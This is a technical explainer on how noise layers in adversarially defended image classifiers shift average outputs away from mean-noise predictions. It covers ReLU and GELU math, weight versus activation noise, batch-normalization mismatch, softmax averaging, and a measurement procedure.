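# Prediction bias from stochastic layers in defended classifiers, and its trade-off with adversarial robustness

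## Stochastic layers, clean accuracy and what prediction bias means

An image classifier is a neural network that scores a picture for each class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest score. Some researchers defend classifiers against deliberate tampering by using stochastic layers, in which random noise slightly changes the weights or internal signals each time the network runs. The noise hampers attackers, but it also shifts the network's average output on ordinary pictures away from the output it would give with the noise held at its mean. This shift is called prediction bias.

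The tampering produces adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier err. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph of a bagel that a network labels as a piano after such a change. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives an exact definition. For an input x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, an input z is adversarial if it is a valid image, lies within a distance ε of x, and gets its highest score for a class other than c. The distance is often the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), and a common limit is ε = 8/255, which is 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale of pixel brightness.

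A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and all its weights, so it can compute gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes with each pixel. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. A query-only attacker can submit inputs and read the replies, which may contain the scores for every class or just the winning label. It can also build a substitute network and look for inputs that fool it, since these may also fool the original.

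The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and projects the image back inside the limit after each one. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines two PGD variants that set their step size automatically, another gradient attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's scores. They built it because weak attacks make defences look better than they are. AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the published figure for all but two of more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers.

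PGD also gave the field its main defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed choosing the weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label and δ the attacker's change to the input. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the attacked inputs. This is adversarial training. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of test images correctly under a white-box iterative attack.

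Clean accuracy, often called natural accuracy, is the share of unattacked test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right after a stated attack with a given size limit. The accuracy gap is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a randomized network with 86.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.10% robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with a size limit of 8/255, a gap of 10.71 points.

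### Where the noise goes

The output of a stochastic network can be written as f(x, ω), where ω stands for all the random numbers in one run. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) defines a stochastic classifier in essentially this way. One sample of ω is called a draw, and fixing it leaves an ordinary deterministic network. A white-box attacker may therefore know the full distribution of ω but not which draw the defender will use to classify the tampered image. Attackers respond with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws. The PGD figure of 76.10% above comes from an attack that averaged over five draws.

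For the noise itself, let h be a layer's activations (the numbers it passes on), W its weights, g a fresh set of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, σ the noise level, and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry. The common forms are:

- additive noise on activations: ĥ = h + σg
- additive noise on weights: Ŵ = W + σg
- multiplicative noise: ĥ = h ⊙ (1 + σg), or the same operation on W
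- random masking: ĥ = (h ⊙ m) / p, where each entry of m is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0

*Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) covers both additive forms with one formula, v + αη, where v can be the input, the weights or the activations. The noise η has the same standard deviation as the entries of v, and training sets the coefficient α.

Noise on weights and noise on activations behave differently even at the same σ. A layer with noisy weights computes (W + σg)h = Wh + σgh, and each entry of gh has a standard deviation equal to the length of the vector h. The disturbance therefore grows with the activations, whereas additive noise on activations stays the same size. The effect also depends on which layer is noisy. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that noise on the first layer is essentially noise on the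 image.

Published defences vary these forms. *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (Ma, Dong and Xu, 2023) multiplies a layer's input by μ + σδ, where δ is standard Gaussian noise and training adjusts both μ and σ. Stochastic activation pruning applies a random mask that keeps each activation with a probability that depends on its size, then scales up the activations it keeps to compensate. The mask in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) can take any value between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the features it multiplies. Noise can also be correlated across units: *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) tests Gaussian noise with a covariance that follows differences between a layer's own activations.

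### Prediction bias and the spread between draws

The prediction bias on a clean input x is

b(x) = E[f(x, ω)] − f(x, ω̄)

where E is the average over draws and ω̄ is the mean of ω. It is a vector with one entry per class. Holding the noise at its mean is not always the same as removing the stochastic layer. Additive noise with mean zero disappears, but the layer of Ma, Dong and Xu goes on multiplying its input by the trained μ.

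Ma, Gao and colleagues studied this quantity before it was used in this field. Their paper, *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016), concerns dropout, a training method that switches off random units. Dropout networks are usually trained with random masks, but predictions are then made with a single network whose activations are scaled by the masks' mean. Their "inference gap" is the error this causes, measured as the length of the difference between the mean output over masks and the scaled network's output, averaged over inputs. In mathematics, E[φ(X)] − φ(E[X]) is called the Jensen gap of a function φ, and *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (2025) uses the same name. The bias b(x) is therefore the Jensen gap of the network as a function of its noise.

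The value of b(x) depends on what f outputs. It is a shift in scores if f outputs raw scores and a shift in probabilities if f outputs probabilities, and the shift in probabilities can be large when the shift in scores is small. Work on dropout offers a hint of this. *An Empirical Analysis of Dropout in Piecewise Linear Networks* (2013) found that the mean-scaled network approximates the geometric mean over all sub-networks remarkably well, which amounts to averaging log-probabilities. The result may not hold for the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

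Prediction bias differs from the spread between draws, which is how much the outputs on one input vary from draw to draw. Even in a single unit, one can rise while the other falls. Suppose the unit's input is 0 and the noise adds +1 or −1 with equal chance. If the unit passes its input on unchanged, the outputs are +1 and −1. They average 0, which is also the output at mean noise, so the bias is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the unit is instead a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0, the outputs are 1 and 0. They average 0.5, while the output at mean noise is still 0, so the bias rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation falls to 0.5.

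This matters for reading Ma, Dong and Xu, because they use the words "prediction bias" for something else. The quantity they limit in order to protect clean accuracy is Y₁ − Y₂, the difference between the outputs of two draws. Both draws come from the same distribution, so on a given input this difference averages exactly zero for every network, however large b(x) may be, and its variance is twice the variance of a single output. It is a measure of spread. A network could satisfy a tight limit on Y₁ − Y₂ and still have all its outputs displaced in the same direction. (Neither quantity has anything to do with a skewed training set, with unfair treatment of groups of people, or with the constant "bias term" that a neuron adds to its weighted input.)

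How much each of the two matters depends on how the defender gets a class from the random network. A single-draw prediction is the class from one run. Ma, Dong and Xu test their defence with single-draw predictions, redrawing the random weights once after the attack. An averaged prediction uses many draws and takes either the class with the highest mean output, which is how Däubener and Fischer define the prediction of a stochastic classifier, or the majority vote. The two methods can disagree when, for example, the correct class wins narrowly in 60% of draws and loses heavily in the other 40%. It then wins the vote but may well not have the highest mean output.

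Averaging over 100 independent draws cuts the standard deviation of the output to a tenth but doesn't change b(x), which is by definition the part that remains after averaging. For the same reason, stable results over repeated tests are not evidence of a small bias. Ma, Dong and Xu repeated their CIFAR-10 evaluation of one network and found a clean accuracy of 83.69% with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. This small spread makes it unlikely that the result came from a lucky run, but the same b(x) affected every run.

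### Changed compared with what?

"How much did the noise change?" has at least three answers, because there are three baselines in use.

The definition of b(x) compares the network with a copy of itself whose noise is held at its mean. Only the noise differs, so this is the cleanest way to isolate its effect at test time. The comparison is useful only if the network still classifies sensibly with the noise at its mean. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that picks at random among parallel blocks with separately initialised weights. Averaging those weights would probably give a network that classifies poorly, and b(x) would then be large without meaning much.

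Most papers on defences compare a noisy network with a separately trained one without noise. This helps a practitioner choose between the two networks, but it doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of other changes in training. The choice of comparison network can even determine whether noise appears to raise or lower accuracy. Rakin and colleagues trained a network adversarially with noise on its weights, and it reached 84.89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They report that this is 1.1 points higher than the same architecture trained adversarially without noise. Without adversarial training, the noise coefficients shrank almost to zero and the network reached 92.11% clean accuracy, but its accuracy under PGD attack was 0%. The defended network's clean accuracy is 7.2 points lower than this, and adversarial training presumably accounts for most or all of the loss.

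The remaining baseline is the truth. For a numerical target y, the average error splits into two parts:

E[f(x, ω)] − y = b(x) + (f(x, ω̄) − y)

The last bracket is the error of the network at mean noise. If it has the opposite sign to b(x), the prediction bias makes the average output better. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (Eckstein and Srinivasan, 2026) observed this in small networks, mostly recurrent ones (which feed their own state back in), on tasks such as computing sin(x). When the networks were trained with enough noise inside the activation function, test error was lowest with the noise still on, near its training level. Removing the noise raised the average error because the weights had adapted to the shift it produced. These were not defended image classifiers, but the result is a good reason not to treat a large b(x) as damage in itself. The bias measures how far the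 noise shifts the average output, and whether that shift reduces accuracy depends on where the output would otherwise have been.

### What the noise buys

More noise makes attacks harder to craft, but it usually also moves the classifier's outputs on clean inputs further from their noise-free values. A defender therefore has to weigh the robustness gained against the accuracy lost.

Wang and colleagues measure the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy with a defence efficiency score, Δd/Δt, where Δd is the rise in the share of attacks that fail and Δt is the drop in clean accuracy relative to the unprotected network. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the mean score was 0.8 for dropout at test time, 6.2 for Gaussian noise, 7.4 for adversarial training and 35.4 for their own method, random switching. By this measure, Gaussian noise provided slightly less robustness per point of clean accuracy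 lost than adversarial training, which uses no noise at test time.

The ratio is useful for comparing defences, but it does not isolate prediction bias. Its denominator combines that bias with the spread between draws and any change from retraining, and its numerator depends on how well the attacker handles randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) splits measured robustness into the part that remains when attacker and defender use the same fixed draw and a residual that is due to the randomness and that a better attack can remove.

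## How stochastic layers shift a network's average output

Noise with a mean of zero pushes a signal up as much as down, so one might expect the pushes to cancel over many draws and leave no prediction bias. In a linear layer they do cancel. *Intrinsic uncertainties and where to find them* (2021) gives the mean output of a layer whose input X, weights W and intercept B are independent random variables:

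E[WX + B] = E[W]E[X] + E[B]

When a layer computes WX + B and W, X and B are independent, its average output equals the output with all three held at their means, so the bias is zero at any noise level. Single draws still differ, and for a given input X their variance is Var[W]X² + Var[B].

A stack of linear layers has no bias if each layer draws its own noise, because the mean of a product of independent random numbers is the product of their means. If layers reuse a draw, the average output can shift even though every layer is linear. For example, if the same random weight w, with mean w̄ and standard deviation σ, multiplies a signal twice, the mean factor is w̄² + σ² instead of w̄². When every layer draws fresh noise, any bias must come from the nonlinear parts of the network.

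### A single ReLU unit

Let z be the input to a ReLU unit at mean noise, and add Gaussian noise σg to it. The output is positive only when g exceeds −z/σ. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) integrates z + σg over those values of g and obtains

E[ReLU(z + σg)] = zΦ(z/σ) + σφ(z/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and φ(t) is its density at t. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) traces the formula's first use for neural networks to Frey and Hinton in 1999.

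The mean is always larger than ReLU(z). If z is positive, a big downward push stops at zero while upward pushes pass through in full. If z is negative, downward pushes do nothing and some upward ones get through. For σ = 1 the values are:

| Input z | Output at mean noise | Mean output with noise | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
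| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.083 |

The shift is the same at −1 and 1 because ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, and only the |t|/2 term, which is symmetric about zero, contributes to it. The shift is largest at z = 0, where it equals 0.399σ, and shrinks quickly as z moves away from zero. With σ = 1, it is below 0.0004 at z = ±3. Most of a layer's shift therefore comes from units whose inputs lie within one or two noise standard deviations of zero.

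Noise can also lower an activation function's average output. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies its input t by Φ(t). According to the formula that Wright and colleagues derive for its mean, noise with σ = 1 raises the average output by 0.282 at z = 0 but lowers it by 0.008 at z = ±2. Noise raises the average where a function curves upward and lowers it where the function curves downward, as GELU does beyond about ±1.41. ReLU never curves downward, so noise doesn't lower its average.

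### How the wrong class can win on average

Suppose class A is correct and its score is the output of one ReLU unit with z = 1. Class B's score is the sum of four ReLU units, each with z = −0.2. Every unit gets independent noise with σ = 1. At mean noise A scores 1 and B scores 0, a margin of +1. With the noise on, the mean scores are

- class A: 1.083
- class B: 4 × 0.307 ≈ 1.228

and the mean margin is about −0.14. Class A has one unit well above zero, which gains little. Class B has four units just below zero, and each of them gains a lot.

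Averaging the scores over more draws makes the error more certain. The margin in a single draw has a standard deviation of about 1.35, and A scores higher in about 46% of draws. When the defender averages 100 draws, A scores higher only about 14% of the time, and with 1,000 draws, less than 0.1% of the time.

Whether the noise is independent across units affects those percentages but not the mean margin. If all five units shared the same g, the mean scores would not change, but A would win outright in about 57% of draws. A would then win a majority vote across draws, even though B would still have the higher mean score.

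*Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) states the general rule for a network with one hidden ReLU layer and Gaussian noise on its input, and credits it to Bibi and colleagues. The one-unit formula gives the mean of each hidden unit, with that unit's own noise standard deviation in place of σ, and the output weights then combine those means. The output weights in the example are all 1, but trained networks have weights of both signs, so an upward shift in a hidden unit lowers the score of any class that gives the unit a negative weight. Correlations between hidden units do not affect the mean output, but they do affect its variance, which *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) also derives exactly for a trained network with one ReLU layer.

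### The second-order formula

Deeper networks are harder. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, note that computing a network's output distribution exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every network. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives a usable approximation. Write the noise as ω = ω̄ + δ, where δ has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. For one class score,

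f(x, ω̄ + δ) ≈ f(x, ω̄) + ∇f·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the noise and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes its curvature. The gradient term averages to zero. The quadratic term does not, because squares can't cancel one another the way positive and negative pushes do. What remains is

b(x) ≈ ½ tr(HΣ)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the noise entries are independent and all have standard deviation σ, this becomes σ²/2 times the trace of H, so doubling a small σ roughly quadruples the bias.

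*Invariant backpropagation* (2015) uses the same expansion for noise on a network's input, *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) for noise on the parameters, and *PRISM* (2026) for noise on a language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text. These papers average a training loss, but the algebra is the same for a class score.

The formula also accounts for the stack of linear layers. The output contains products of noise from different layers, so the diagonal of H is zero. If the noise is independent across layers, Σ is diagonal and the trace is zero. The trace can be nonzero when layers share a draw, because Σ then has off-diagonal entries.

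*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* expands a class's confidence around an image in the same way, but uses the expansion to bound how far a small change to the image can move the confidence. The bound uses the length of the gradient and the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. An attacker can pick that direction, but random noise covers all directions, so upward curvature in some can offset downward curvature in others. An input that is easy to attack may therefore still have a small prediction bias.

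### When the approximation fails

The formula is accurate for a smooth activation and modest noise. For GELU at z = 0, it predicts a shift of 0.0160 when σ = 0.2, and the exact value is 0.0156. When σ = 1, it predicts 0.399, about 40% above the exact value of 0.282.

*PRISM* gives the neglected terms as order σ³ for a sufficiently smooth function. With Gaussian noise, the cubic terms average to zero, so the error is of order σ⁴ if the fourth derivatives are bounded. Kuang and Lin show that ignoring curvature, by treating the network as linear around the mean, generally gives an error of order σ² because it omits the shift in the mean. Their method, which matches the mean and covariance exactly at each layer, has an error of order σ⁴. The proof requires bounded derivatives up to the fourth order, a condition that GELU meets but ReLU does not.

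The formula can miss the bias in a ReLU network because ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. In the example with classes A and B, none of the five units sits exactly on the kink, so the formula gives a bias of zero and a mean margin of +1, but the true mean margin is −0.14. Zero curvature at the mean noise is therefore no evidence that a ReLU network has little bias.

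The shift also scales differently with σ. At z = 0, a unit's shift is proportional to σ rather than σ², so halving the noise halves the shift. At z = 1, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the shift from 0.083 to 0.004, because the noise then pushes the unit's input across the kink much less often. A network has units at many distances from the kink, so its total shift need not follow any simple power of σ.

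### Gaussian input noise and the heat equation

When the noise is Gaussian and acts on the image itself, the mean output at x is a weighted average of the network's outputs around x. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, connected this averaging to the heat kernel, the function that describes how heat spreads from a point. If u(x, t) is the mean output when the noise has variance t, then

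∂u/∂t = ½ Δu, with u(x, 0) = f(x)

where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u with respect to the pixels. Averaging lowers a peak in a class's score and raises a trough, much as a hot spot cools and a cold spot warms. Randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies images by averaging over Gaussian noise, takes its decisions from a landscape smoothed in this way.

The second-order formula corresponds to one step of this process, from t = 0 to t = σ², with the curvature fixed at its starting value. But the curvature changes as t increases. For a ReLU unit at z = 1, it starts at zero and grows as the kink at z = 0 spreads outward, and its effects over time add up to the exact shift of 0.083. *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks* (2020) divides the process into many short steps, each with its own curvature.

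Grandvalet and colleagues were responding to earlier work on training with noisy inputs. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) discussed an expansion in which the noise adds a penalty term to the training error. He warned that this term contains second derivatives, has no lower bound and can cause difficulties if used directly. The heat-kernel argument shows that the accuracy of such expansions depends on how smooth the network is globally, not just at the point of expansion. For example, the ReLU unit is perfectly smooth at z = 1, but the expansion there misses the entire shift in its average output.

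### Weight noise and multiplicative noise

The disturbance from weight noise grows with the incoming activations hᵢ. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, give the variance of a unit's input as

s² = σ² Σᵢ hᵢ²

and the ReLU formula applies with s in place of σ. A small σ can therefore produce a large shift in a wide layer. With 400 incoming activations of 0.5 each and σ = 0.05, s is 0.5, and a unit at z = 0 shifts by about 0.2. Doubling the activations, or having four times as many of them, doubles both s and the shift.

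Weight noise and additive noise affect the bias differently as the signal grows. If all the activations entering a layer without intercepts double, z doubles under either kind of noise. Under weight noise, the standard deviation s also doubles, so the shift remains the same fraction of the signal. Under additive noise, the standard deviation does not change, and the shift shrinks as z moves away from zero.

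For multiplicative noise on the incoming activations, the result of Kingma and colleagues becomes

s² = σ² Σᵢ hᵢ² wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight on activation i. The size of the shift now depends heavily on where the noise acts. If it multiplies a unit's summed input z just before the ReLU, it matters only when 1 + σg is negative. At σ = 0.2 that requires a draw five standard deviations below the mean, so the shift is practically zero. The same noise one step earlier can have a large effect if big positive and negative contributions nearly cancel in the sum. With contributions of +5 and −5, z is 0 and s is 1.41, and the unit's mean output rises from 0 to 0.56. The noise level alone says little about the bias, even for two multiplicative layers in the same network.

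Random pruning, or masking, is also multiplicative noise. Dividing the surviving activations by the keep probability p leaves each activation's mean unchanged, so the output of the next linear map is unbiased. The ReLU after that map then introduces bias.

Random pruning can shift a unit's average output even when rescaling preserves its average input. Suppose a unit with weights +1 and −1 receives two activations of 1, and a mask independently keeps each with probability ½ and doubles the survivors. The unit's input is then 0, 2, −2 or 0 with equal probability, so it still averages 0. The ReLU turns these values into 0, 2, 0 and 0, which average 0.5, whereas the output without pruning is 0. Lowering the keep probability p makes the shift larger, because the variance of a rescaled activation h is h²(1/p − 1). Stochastic activation pruning rescales on the same principle. In *Stochastic Activation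 Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) include the necessary condition that the average output would be unchanged "if the model was linear".

### From layer to layer

After the first ReLU, the noise no longer has a mean of zero. The next layer receives this shifted noise, and its nonlinearity adds another shift. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) describes this recursively, expanding the accumulated noise at each layer around the accumulated noise at the previous layer.

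A chain of two ReLU units shows why the shift in one unit's mean output is not enough to predict the shift in the next unit's. The first unit has z = 0 and noise with σ = 1. The second subtracts 0.5 from the first unit's output before applying its ReLU. With the noise fixed at its mean, both outputs are 0. When the noise varies, the first unit's output averages 0.399. If the second unit received this average as a constant input, it would still output 0, since 0.399 − 0.5 is negative. Its actual mean output is 0.198, because the first unit's output exceeds 0.5 in some draws.

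Any layer-by-layer calculation must therefore track the spread as well as the mean. Wright and colleagues do this by passing a mean vector and a covariance matrix from layer to layer, treating the input to each activation function as Gaussian. For the two-unit chain, such a calculation gives 0.186, close to the true 0.198. But the approximation can fail badly, as a counterexample by Kuang and Lin shows. A hidden unit outputs either 0 or 2, and the next unit responds only to values above 3, so the final output is always 0. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the hidden unit exceeds 3 about 2% of the time, so the approximation gives a nonzero mean, which grows without limit as the output weight increases.

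Correlations between units do not affect the mean output of a single hidden layer, but they change the variance that enters the next one. Kuang and Lin consider a layer of identical units that all carry the same Gaussian signal with variance 1, followed by a unit that averages them. With 100 units, treating them as independent gives the average a variance of 0.01, but the true variance is 1. The mean output of a ReLU applied to that average would shift by 0.399, whereas the calculation that assumes independence gives 0.040. Dropout creates this kind of correlation because dropping an activation removes it from the inputs of every unit it feeds in the next layer.

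Weight noise compounds in an additional way because the variance it adds at a unit depends on the mean square of the incoming activations, which noise in earlier layers has already raised. For example, a ReLU unit at z = 0 outputs zero when the noise is fixed at its mean, so noise on its outgoing weights has no effect. When noise with σ = 1 is added to its input, its mean squared output rises to 0.5, and noise on the outgoing weights then adds variance at the units they feed.

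The bias in a class score does not necessarily grow with depth. Each ReLU's average output shifts upward, but the weights after it can be positive or negative, so the shifts may partly cancel before the output.

### Logits and probabilities

The last nonlinear step in most classifiers is the softmax, which converts each class's raw score, or logit, into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A defender who averages over random draws can average either the logits or the probabilities, and the predicted class sometimes depends on which is averaged.

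Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and A's logit is 1 higher than B's in 75% of draws and 5 lower in the other 25%. The mean difference is −0.5, so averaging the logits favours B. The probability of A is 0.731 in most draws and 0.007 in the rest, so averaging the probabilities gives 0.55, which favours A. The softmax limits how much an extreme draw can contribute, since a probability can't fall below zero however far behind the logit is.

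With two classes, mean logits and mean probabilities can favour different classes only if the gap between the two logits has a lopsided distribution. If the gap varies symmetrically around its mean, averaging moves the probability towards ½ but never past it. For example, a lead of 2 logits gives class A a probability of 0.88. If noise changes that lead to 0 or 4 with equal chance, A's mean probability is 0.74 and A still wins. With three classes, the winners can differ even when the noise is symmetric. Suppose A's logit is fixed at 1 and C's at 0, while B's is 4.9 or −3.1 with equal chance. B's mean logit is 0.9, so A wins on mean logits. B wins on mean probabilities by 0.49 to 0.37, because B gets nearly all the probability in half the draws, while A and C split most of it in the other half. ReLU layers also tend to produce lopsided distributions, since they cut off one side of the noise.

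Averaging the logits from separate draws and then applying the softmax gives the normalized geometric mean of the draws' probabilities, which dropout's mean-scaled network approximates. Such a network can still have a sizeable bias in its mean probabilities. The moment calculations of Wright and colleagues don't determine this bias, because for a softmax classifier they stop at the logits.

### Batch normalization and noise switched on or off

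Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers. During training, such a layer subtracts the mean of each signal over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of the mean and variance, which it uses at test time. If the noise is on while the layer collects these averages but off at test time, or the other way round, the averages no longer match the signal's statistics.

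Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, analysed this for dropout. For a signal with mean c and variance v across images, dropout with keep probability p and rescaling leaves the mean at c but raises the variance to (c² + v)/p − c². When dropout is off at test time, the variance returns to v. For c = 0 and p = ½, the variance that batch normalization stored during training is therefore twice the real one, so the layer divides by too large a number and its normalized signal has a standard deviation of about 0.71 instead of 1. The error passes to the next layers, where it can grow and displace the means.

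Li and colleagues isolated the effect by changing only the stored normalization statistics. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with dropout directly before some of its normalization layers. Its test error was 32.45%. When they passed the training images through again with dropout off and re-estimated the means and variances, the error fell to 26.57%. The same architecture trained without dropout had an error of 23.73%, so the stale statistics accounted for about two thirds of the difference. With a convolution between dropout and normalization, the error was only 25.50% before re-estimation and 25.20% after. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) had earlier proposed a similar correction in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, updating the stored variances with dropout off after training.

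In the opposite case, noise is introduced only after training. Tsai, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Processing-In-Memory Neural Networks via Noise-Aware Normalization*, simulated the errors of analog chips by adding noise to the weights of networks already trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. At one noise setting, accuracy was 49.92% for a 34-layer network and 9.32% for a 101-layer one. Recomputing the normalization statistics with the noise present raised accuracy to 72.07% and 76.25%, respectively.

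These figures overstate the effect of zero-mean noise. At that setting, the simulated noise enlarged every weight by 6% on average, with random variation of only about 1.3%. Much of the damage probably came from the systematic enlargement, which is easily corrected by recomputing the statistics. The enlargement could also explain the steeper fall in the deeper network, since it too can build up over layers.

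A normalization layer with fixed stored statistics only subtracts one constant and multiplies by another, so it creates no bias of its own, but it does affect how much of the shift from earlier layers gets through. If the statistics were collected with the noise on, the stored mean includes the average shift over the training images. Subtracting it removes that average from the noisy network's signal and leaves only the part of the shift that varies from image to image. If the statistics were collected without noise, the whole shift gets through.

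Stored normalization statistics complicate the definition of b(x), which compares the noisy network with a copy whose noise is fixed at its mean. If a defence trains with noise and keeps it on at test time, the statistics suit the noisy network but are wrong for the copy. A large b(x) may then reflect a badly normalized copy more than any harm to the defended classifier. If the noise is added only after training, the statistics are wrong for the noisy network instead. Re-estimating them separately for each network would change b(x) again, so a measured bias is hard to interpret without knowing which statistics were used.

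## When the shift changes the predicted class, and how to measure it

A shift in a network's average output reduces accuracy only where it changes which class has the highest score. That depends on the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin is 5 with the noise at its mean, a shift of −0.3 reduces it to 4.7 and the prediction stays correct, but the same shift takes a margin of 0.2 to −0.1, which makes the average output wrong.

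### From output shift to error

Take one image and one rival class. Let m be the margin at mean noise, b the average change in the margin when the noise is on, and s the standard deviation of the margin from draw to draw. If the margin is roughly Gaussian over draws, then

P(a single draw is wrong) ≈ Φ(−(m + b)/s)

Averaging the logits of K independent draws leaves the mean margin at m + b but cuts the spread to s/√K, so the averaged prediction is wrong with probability Φ(−√K(m + b)/s). As K grows, this falls to 0 if m + b is positive and rises to 1 if it is negative. For m = 1 and s = 0.5:

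| Shift b | Mean margin | Error, 1 draw | Error, 10 draws averaged | Error, 100 draws averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.7 | 8.1% | under 0.001% | practically 0 |
| −1.2 | −0.2 | 65.5% | 89.7% | 99.997% |

With b = −0.3, a single draw is wrong 8% of the time, and averaging removes this error. With b = −1.2, a single draw is right about 34% of the time, but the averaged prediction is always wrong. On a test set made up of these two kinds of image, averaging would lower accuracy if more than 19% of the images had b = −1.2.

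Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, derived the same formula for a different source of randomness, the choice of training data. He pointed out that when the average estimate lies on the wrong side of the decision threshold, reducing the variance raises the error rate.

Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, turned this into an exact rule that needs no Gaussian assumption. Applied to noise draws, with two classes and unambiguous labels, it gives

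single-draw error = B + (1 − 2B)V

where B is 1 if the majority vote is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the share of draws that disagree with the vote. For the two images in the table, the rule gives 0 + 0.081 and 1 − 0.345. Domingos calls B the bias, but it isn't b(x). The image with b = −0.3 has a real shift in its output and a B of zero. With more than two classes, disagreement with a wrong majority helps less, because some of the dissenting draws pick another wrong class.

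With more than two classes, the formula needs a separate m, b and s for each rival to the correct class. Suppose the correct class always scores 1, and two rivals score +1.5 and −1.5, swapping scores at random. One rival scores 1.5 in every draw, so every single-draw prediction is wrong, but each rival averages 0, so the averaged prediction is right. In general, the single-draw error probability lies between the largest of the rivals' individual error probabilities and their sum.

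Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) used a Gaussian model of this kind for classifiers with noise on the image in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, and found that it fitted the outputs of small residual networks well. However, they assumed that the noise does not change the mean logits, which sets b to zero. They justified this by treating the network as linear near the image, which removes the bias by construction.

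They also bound the chance of an error for any distribution. It is at most the sum of s²/(m + b)² over the rivals, provided every mean margin is positive. For the image with b = −0.3, this guarantees only that the chance of an error is below 51%, while the Gaussian formula gives 8.1%.

The Gaussian formula can be wrong when the distribution is lopsided. In the earlier example with five ReLU units sharing one random number, class A had a mean margin of −0.14 but won 57% of draws, whereas the formula would give it less than 50%. Friedman recommends using the median instead of the mean in such cases, and here the median correctly identifies A as the majority class. Comparing the error rate the formula gives with the observed share of wrong draws is a quick test of whether the formula suits a given network.

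### A measurement procedure

To measure b(x) and its effect on accuracy, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the clean test images, the trained weights and the batch normalization statistics, and note whether those statistics came from runs with or without noise.
2. Run the network once on each image with the noise at its mean, and store the logits, the probabilities and the predicted class.
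3. Run K independent draws on each image and store the same outputs.
4. Subtract the mean-noise logits from the average logits, and the mean-noise probabilities from the average probabilities.
5. Compute the standard deviation of each logit, and of the margin against each close rival.
6. Count the images whose averaged prediction differs from the mean-noise prediction, separating right-to-wrong, wrong-to-right and wrong-to-wrong changes.
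7. Record the accuracy of the mean-noise network, the mean accuracy of single draws and the accuracy of the averaged prediction.
8. Break these accuracies down by class.

The accuracy lost to the shift is mean-noise accuracy minus averaged accuracy, and the accuracy the defender loses by using only one draw is averaged accuracy minus single-draw accuracy.

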